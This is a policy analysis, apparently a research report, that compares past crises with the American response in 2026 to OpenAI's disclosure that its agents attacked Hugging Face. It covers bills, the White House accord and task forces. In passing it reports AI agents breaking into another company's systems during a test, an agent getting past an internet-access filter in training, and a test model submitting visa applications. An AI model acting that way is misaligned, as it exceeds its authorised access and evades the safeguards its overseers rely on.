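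The ozone layer is the most successful case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted controls for about a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The hole added urgency, but an agreement was already within reach because the United Nations Environment Programme had spent years on negotiations and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to make money from substitutes.

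Pandemics have led to weaker reforms. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger reporting rules, but the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no new treaty. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, but nobody has the power to enforce it and the United States stayed out. Two of the conditions were met, because the World Health Organization already existed and the harm crossed borders, but they weren't enough to produce a stronger agreement.

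An AI incident could meet the second and third conditions if a developer's records identified the cause and the victims were in several countries. It would be much less likely to meet the others. I put only moderate weight on this list because it comes from a handful of famous cases, and someone who already knows how each one ended can usually find conditions that explain the outcome.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for pessimism. In its model, two developers are racing, and each compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from following. A disaster would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it. Learning that disasters are worse than expected therefore lowers both payoffs by the same amount and doesn't change the choice between them. A developer that considers its own system safer than its rival's may even hurry,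 to keep the more dangerous system from arriving first. The paper's main exception is that the disaster could lead governments to make developers pay for the damage they do to others.

The assumption of equal harm suits a limited incident much less well than a catastrophe that threatens everyone. BP paid far more for Deepwater Horizon than Exxon or Shell did, and a developer whose model had killed people could expect lawsuits that its rivals would not face.

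### Major cyber intrusions

*Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, and the American government tried one for cyberattacks. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used it to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation that December, after it had run for months. On 7 May 2021 criminals caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel.

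President Biden signed an order on cybersecurity five days later, 150 days after the SolarWinds operation became public. Among other things, it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts who would investigate serious incidents roughly as the NTSB investigates air crashes. The board started work in February 2022 and never reviewed SolarWinds, although the order had made that review its first task.

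The board had no power to demand documents or punish anyone, but it still had some influence. In an April 2024 report, it blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on avoidable mistakes at the company, and found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained a crucial digital key. A month later Microsoft said it would tie part of its executives' pay to security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

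The board lasted less than four years because it depended on an executive order, and the next administration didn't want it. FEMA's Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters, ended the same way. President Clinton's FEMA director started it in 1997, and the Bush administration closed it in 2001. Birkland explains that closing it was easy because Congress had never required the programme and few people outside Washington fought for it. Adding SolarWinds to the earlier eight cases would make it the sixth failure and lower the estimate to 4/11.

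An existing regulator did more after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The TSA had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks of the attack, it issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipeline companies. Software as a whole had no such regulator, so the makers of the software those companies used mostly got no new duties.

Cyber intrusions have much in common with AI incidents. The attackers are often abroad, governments use the same techniques, and a few large suppliers hold evidence that investigators need. But no cyberattack has killed Americans on the scale of 9/11. Wiener pointed out that an accident may cause more scandal in a society that has become safer, and most people expect an airliner to arrive but are used to computers that keep needing security updates. The weak response to SolarWinds may therefore be a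 poor guide to how people would respond to a deadly AI attack.

### The financial crisis of 2008

The introduction to *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) groups the financial panic of 2008 with Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima as events that overturned people's expectations about risk. Three features of the panic make it a candidate precedent for an AI incident.

A few private companies were central to the 2008 financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day the American government lent $85 billion to an insurer, AIG, because it feared what a second collapse would do to AIG's customers. A government that depends on an AI developer's models could face a similar choice, and might rescue a company it would otherwise want to punish.

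The 2008 financial crisis also spread across borders through contracts. AIG's worst losses came from a unit run largely from London, which had promised to compensate banks in Europe and the United States if certain debts went bad. German banks had bought securities based on American mortgages. A fault in a widely used AI model could reach many countries in the same way, because companies everywhere would have built the model into their products.

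The mortgage securities were also opaque. Banks combined thousands of home loans into securities, then combined parts of those securities into new ones. Rating agencies judged many of them almost risk-free. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their holdings. Buyers of AI are in a somewhat similar position when they rely on test scores for a system whose workings nobody can fully explain. The comparison is limited because an analyst with enough time could trace a mortgage security back to a list of individual loans, and a model contains no equivalent list.

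Finance differs from AI in two ways. Banks had several regulators before the crisis, although in 2000 Congress had put most of the contracts that later ruined AIG outside their control. Mortgage securities also have no military use, so the military did not argue for keeping them.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists sometimes make viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start, but the same knowledge could help someone cause one. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop such work, and they resumed it a year later.

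In the summer of 2014, dozens of staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers at another government site found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but in October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review process for such experiments.

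This is encouraging for people who hope that near misses with AI will be enough. But the government was able to impose the pause through its own grants because it paid for much of the research. Private investors pay for frontier AI. The government could stop buying a developer's models, but that would hurt the company without stopping its work.

COVID-19 was a far larger shock but had less effect on this research, at least at first. Scientists still dispute the virus's origin. In its 2023 catalogue, AI Impacts recorded some attempts to ban the riskiest experiments after the pandemic but no significant change of policy. President Trump ordered new restrictions on federal funding for such experiments in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak and under a different administration. A researcher who concluded in 2023 that the pandemic had failed to change policy might have to reconsider.

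The slow reaction is relevant to the argument that an AI disaster would bring a tough response because, unlike a pandemic, it would obviously be man-made. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) imagines a large technology company whose AI agents kill many people in public. Grieving families blame the engineers, politicians compete to condemn the company, and Congress creates an FDA-like agency for AI. A commenter, Donald Hobson, responds by imagining a nuclear explosion in a city, where experts disagree over whether an AI system, human hackers, terrorists or an accident caused it. A year later the case against AI is fairly convincing, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which system was involved. The two scenarios differ mainly in how quickly people learn whom to blame, and the pandemic is closer to Hobson's.

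### Scoring the six candidates

The tables below compare the six candidates with frontier AI on the four differences. A score of 2 means the case closely resembles AI on that point, 1 that it partly does, and 0 that it hardly does. The scores are judgements, and another careful reader could score several differently. The first three differences concern the industry, so their scores are the same for every type of AI incident.

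| Candidate | No domain regulator | A few private companies | Global and dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0: the NRC licensed every civilian reactor | 0: dozens of utilities, which barely competed | 1: nuclear technology has military uses, but the harm stayed local |
| 9/11 | 0: the FAA wrote the security rules | 1: a few airlines carried most passengers, but many contractors did the screening | 1: aviation is global and the hijackers used airliners as weapons, but armies don't rely on them |
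| Deepwater Horizon | 0: the MMS policed drilling | 1: large oil companies led the industry, alongside many smaller operators | 0: rigs aren't weapons, and a halt at home prevented spills at home |
| Cyber intrusions | 2: no agency licenses software in general | 1: a few suppliers dominate, among thousands | 2: attacks cross borders and governments use the same methods |
| 2008 financial crisis | 1: banks had regulators, but important contracts escaped them | 2: a handful of companies could bring down the system | 1: losses crossed borders, but the products had no military use |
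| Pathogen research | 1: rules cover listed germs and federal grants, with gaps between them | 0: mostly universities and public laboratories | 2: laboratories everywhere can do it, and the results could help make weapons |

Each type of incident needs its own traceability score, because misuse can be hidden, an accident can cause diffuse harm, and the explanation for an unauthorised action may be in the developer's records.

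| Candidate | Misuse | Accident | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0: nobody was hiding | 1: the meltdown was obvious, but any cancers were untraceable | 1: investigators needed the plant's records, but knew the source at once |
| 9/11 | 0: the FBI named the hijackers within days | 0: the harm was sudden, visible and deliberate | 0: the explanation lay with the attackers, not in a company's records |
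| Deepwater Horizon | 0: nobody was hiding | 1: the source was obvious, but three companies shared the fault | 1: BP held much of the evidence, but everyone knew the source |
| Cyber intrusions | 2: intruders can stay hidden for months | 1: one flaw can harm many victims unnoticed, but there is usually an attacker to find | 2: victims often need a supplier's records to explain a break-in |
| 2008 financial crisis | 1: some sellers concealed risks, but they sold openly | 2: losses spread widely and had many causes | 1: only the companies knew their exposure, but the failing ones were easy to identify |
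| Pathogen research | 2: a deliberate release can look natural | 2: so can a laboratory leak | 1: outsiders need the laboratory's records, but a virus leaves no log of its actions |

Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon score only 1 or 2 out of 8 for every type of incident. The next table gives the totals for the three newer candidates, first with all four features and then with each feature left out in turn.

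| Features counted | Misuse | Accident | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Cyber 7, finance 5, pathogens 5 | Cyber 6, finance 6, pathogens 5 | Cyber 7, finance 5, pathogens 4 |
| Without the regulator | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 4 | Finance 5, cyber 4, pathogens 4 | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 3 |
| Without the number of companies | Cyber 6, pathogens 5, finance 3 | Cyber 5, pathogens 5, finance 4 | Cyber 6, pathogens 4, finance 3 |
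| Without global and dual-use | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 3 | Finance 5, cyber 4, pathogens 3 | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 2 |
| Without traceability | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 3 | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 3 | Cyber 5, finance 4, pathogens 3 |

Cyber intrusions rank first for misuse and for unauthorised action whichever feature one drops. Second place is less stable, since finance and pathogen research swap places when one drops the number of companies. For accidents, first place also depends on which feature one drops. Finance ranks first in two of the four tests, cyber intrusions rank first in one, and cyber intrusions and pathogen research tie for first in the other.

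The low scores of the three famous disasters are much less informative than they look. The four features are a list of ways in which AI differs from those disasters, so the disasters were bound to score low. The other three candidates were included because they seemed to share some of the features. Comparing those three with each other is fairer, but cyber intrusions still have an advantage, because frontier AI is software and an AI incident may itself be a cyber intrusion.

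The tables also leave out the shock of many sudden deaths, which did much to produce the TSA. If an attacker used AI to kill thousands of people, that shock would be a fifth feature, on which 9/11 scores 2 and cyber intrusions score 0. With equal weights, cyber intrusions would still lead by 7 to 4. The fifth feature would have to count more than two and a half times as much as each of the others for 9/11 to lead. That weight isn't absurd for mass death, given how quickly Congress created the TSA, and nobody knows what Congress would have done if SolarWinds had killed as many people as 9/11.

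## Observed responses to the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the months that followed are a partial test of the forecast. By 4 December, 136 days later, developers had paused some of their own work and signed a voluntary accord, President Trump had set up a task force, and members of Congress had introduced several bills. But no American official had gained a new legal power to inspect a frontier developer or stop it from releasing a model.

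These incidents are only a partial test of the three precedents because they killed nobody. It would be unreasonable to expect a few computer break-ins to affect Congress as much as the 2,977 deaths on 9/11 did. Three Mile Island is therefore the fairest of the three comparisons on harm.

### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August, day 28, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some riskier training for several weeks.

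OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

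These pauses stopped real work, and no official stopped any in the months after the disclosure. But each company decided what to stop and when it was safe to restart. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made both decisions for every utility waiting for a licence.

### Bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and a developer that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries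 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the new Congress arrived in January.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and they were taking a test at the time.

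The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was mostly written before the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that they drew it from a broader draft they had released on 4 June. The Act would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The government would license competing private organisations to check developers' work and could revoke the licence of any that did this badly.

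The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This power would cover unreleased models, but the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met the condition. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

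By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. One dispute is about state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would also require developers to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

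The American AI Security Act would give the most power to a security agency. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law set a similar deadline for the FDA. The NSA already has expert staff, as the FDA did then, so this bill would require fewer new people than one that created an agency.

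Other members of Congress want better investigations. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to look for the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. ExecutiveGov notes that the board could not regulate or enforce rules. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, and it would belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. Senator Edward Markey proposed a separate five-member board in September. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says that board could subpoena evidence and would also study near misses.

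Either board would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed only by presidential order. Markey's board would also fix a weakness in the outside investigation at OpenAI, where the company decided what the investigators could see.

Congress moved faster on other AI issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. House leaders from both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, an idea that gained momentum from a scandal at Nvidia. Neither measure has much to do with the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could act on AI that autumn, but it put electricity prices and competition with China ahead of the safety of frontier models.

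### The White House accord and the task forces

The White House accord of 29 September, day 70, asks companies to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the text says that turning the steps into law may later make sense. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

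Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the six signatories. Each signatory is inspected only by an auditor it hires. INPO's inspectors came from the rest of the industry, and a utility couldn't replace them with more lenient ones.

On 4 October, day 75, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says the announcement gave the group no stated authority and no role in enforcing the accord.

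The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), at its first official meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers and didn't discuss new laws or rules. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government about break-ins and other problems. The Force's leaders told companies that they wouldn't tolerate delayed notification, but didn't say what the penalty would be.

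Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, might let the industry create its own self-regulatory organisation. American finance has one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the business because the law requires most of them to belong and the commission supervises it. A similar body for AI would also need a law, since Clayton can't make membership compulsory by himself.

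The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, day 107. It targets foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is the only new federal body backed by binding powers, because prosecutors can use existing criminal law. But its stated purpose is mainly to protect American AI from outsiders, whereas in the Hugging Face case the American AI was the attacker.

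Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes one purpose of the controls as ensuring that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is the clearest sign that the year's incidents influenced the content of the official response as well as its timing. The deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies meet their commitments, although the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

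| Response | Is it binding? | Who gains authority | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pauses (from day 28) | No | Nobody; each company decides | OpenAI had ended its August pause; its September pause had no fixed end |
| AI Kill Switch Act (day 2) | If enacted | Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (day 2) | If enacted | Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | Trahan is rewriting it |
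| White House accord (day 70) | No | Nobody | Companies are setting up controls |
| Super Intelligence Force (day 75) | No stated powers | The Director of National Intelligence, as coordinator | Its review runs to 12 February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force (day 107) | It enforces existing law | Nobody gains a new power | In operation |
| National Cyber and AI Investigations Board | It could not issue rules | A new board inside Homeland Security | A House bill |
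| American AI Security Act (day 112) | If enacted | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | In two House committees |
| Commitments of 3 December (day 135) | No | Nobody | First deadline is 31 December |

### The position on day 136

Congress appears to have enacted no law on frontier AI safety by 4 December. The next table shows what had happened within the same number of days after each of the older disasters.

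| Event | Date of day 136 | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 11 August 1979 | A presidential commission was investigating, with the power to subpoena witnesses; the NRC had stopped licensing new reactors; the utilities were planning INPO |
| 9/11 | 25 January 2002 | Bush had signed the USA Patriot Act (day 45) and the law creating the TSA (day 69) |
| Deepwater Horizon | 3 September 2010 | Salazar had ordered the break-up of the MMS (day 29), halted deepwater drilling (day 38) and replaced the MMS with a renamed agency (day 59) |
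| OpenAI's disclosure | 4 December 2026 | Six companies had signed a voluntary accord; two task forces were at work; several bills were waiting in Congress |

There is still no major law and no new federal body with its own staff. Someone relying on 9/11 would have predicted the law by now, and probably the new body too. 9/11 was a better guide to who would lead the response, since Clayton, an intelligence chief, chairs the Force and Gottheimer's bill would put the NSA in charge of reviewing models. Congress created Clayton's post in 2004 in response to 9/11.

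Bush also started with a coordinator. On 8 October 2001, 27 days after 9/11, he set up an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House under Tom Ridge, who had little power over the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. The law creating a full department came more than a year later. The Super Intelligence Force could be a similar first step, and it is too early to conclude that it will remain weak. But Bush and Congress both soon wanted something stronger than the Office of Homeland Security, whereas Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

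Based on Deepwater Horizon, one would have expected a quick reorganisation by order and an official halt. There was no equivalent of the MMS to reorganise. The government did have a way to stop a model, since the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic in June, but it took no comparable action against OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own pauses may have made an order seem unnecessary, or officials may have been wary after the June order drew criticism and a lawsuit.

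Anyone using Three Mile Island as a precedent would have expected an independent inquiry, a temporary official halt and an industry body, but no major law. No major law followed, but the precedent was most clearly wrong about the inquiry. Carter created the Kemeny Commission on day 14, and Congress soon let it compel testimony. After 136 days, nobody had a comparable mandate to investigate OpenAI. The Force's report from the science advisers covers AI risks in general, and the outside investigators at OpenAI had to work within the company's limits.

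The accord is a weaker version of the industry body, although it would be unfair to compare it with INPO as it was in 2010. On day 136 INPO was only a plan too, and on day 349 it had just 36 people. Day 349 for AI falls on 5 July 2027, and if the signatories still have no shared inspectors by then, the accord will look poor beside INPO.

Three Mile Island may also set too high a standard, even though nobody died there either. More than 100,000 people temporarily left their homes, and the country followed the crisis for days without knowing how it would end. Most Americans noticed no change when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After the SolarWinds intrusion, which was also invisible to most people, President Biden signed his cybersecurity order two weeks after day 136. By that standard, the response to the AI incidents wasn't slow.

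Treating 21 July as the start also overlooks earlier federal action. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion" of federal oversight in June. The year's most forceful federal action, the order to Anthropic, therefore came before OpenAI's disclosure, and the actions that followed the disclosure were milder. Some of what happened in the autumn would probably have happened without the disclosure.

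### Whether existing law and voluntary reporting are enough

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber law is sufficient. His company was the one attacked, so he has reason to want effective law, but a strict licensing system could hurt its platform for sharing AI models.

A break-in does the same damage whether a person or an AI agent carries it out, and victims can already sue. A general law against hacking also doesn't need a definition of frontier AI, which could soon be out of date. But criminal law has a gap when nobody intended the break-in, and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy evidently see a gap in civil law too. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents, and Trahan has a similar bill.

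Even a good liability law mostly acts after the harm. It would have compensated Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have let an official stop OpenAI's test on 27 June, when the company's own alarm went off. People who expect the next incident to be about as bad as this one can reasonably accept that limit, since a court can set damages for a break-in, but the argument is much weaker for an incident that kills thousands of people.

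The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that voluntary reporting has failed. The Australian government learned about the incident at its Medicare portal only after 84 days, and Anthropic disclosed events that dated back to April. Both delays support the institute's argument, and the Force's warning about delayed notification suggests that officials were unhappy too.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed the connection within a day of finding it, well inside the 15 days that the Kill Switch Act would allow. The delay came earlier, when its staff didn't understand what their own alarms meant. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay, and because the act exempts tests, OpenAI might never have had to report the attack. The better argument for compulsory reporting is that a company with something to hide could have kept quiet, and many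 victims of an AI agent would have no clue pointing to its developer.

### Data centres in the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, gives a slightly different count of 40 out of 41.

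This may not have been the public backlash that CNAS predicted. Lundry, a pollster, thinks it was mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see. The timing supports him, because opposition to data centres began well before July. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council approved land for data centres in February, and residents organised against the decision and overturned it in November. Democrats had begun to campaign on data centres about a year before the election.

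The researchers' own survey of 1,000 American adults in August is more direct evidence. It found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent cited the environment, the most common reason, while 15 percent cited quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Fear of models that break into other companies would most likely fall in that last group, and the survey took place only weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

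But people don't always know or state their real reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent a fear of losing one's job to AI and anger about energy prices. If he is right, some people who mentioned water or noise were also worried about AI itself. That still wouldn't connect their votes to the attack on Hugging Face, because people already feared losing their jobs to AI before July.

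NBC News's exit poll found that data centres were a "crucial" factor for 23 percent of voters and a "major" one for another 33 percent. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, whereas Crowell & Moring say the same 56 percent total was for AI and data centres together. If the second description is right, a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of rogue agents would have given the same answer. CBS News also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but American networks often share exit-poll data, so this may not be an independent result.

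These local measures gave voters very little control over frontier AI itself. A town that bans data centres can't inspect a model or stop its release, and a developer can build somewhere else. Ten of the 47 measures were only advisory.

### Polls on AI and on nuclear power

To measure how an incident affects opinion, a pollster should ask similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Polls on nuclear power come fairly close. In April 1979, just after Three Mile Island, a New York Times and CBS News poll found that about 46 percent of American adults approved of building more nuclear power plants, down from 69 percent in the same pollsters' July 1977 poll. Other polls suggest that support had already fallen to about 60 percent just before the accident, so the accident probably caused only part of the drop.

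The available polls on AI don't form a pair like this. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the figures by party as 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. The November exit polls used a different question and sampled voters instead of all adults, so comparing them with the Annenberg survey can't show whether opinion changed after July.

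Most Americans supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, but the Annenberg survey shows that most, including a majority of Republicans, already wanted more regulation of AI before OpenAI's disclosure. A shift in public opinion was therefore less necessary for AI, and the lack of a law by December is hard to blame on public indifference.

The election may matter more than any change in opinion, even if electricity bills decided it. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They have promised hearings on AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and committees can subpoena evidence. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

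Passing a new law will be harder than getting a hearing. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
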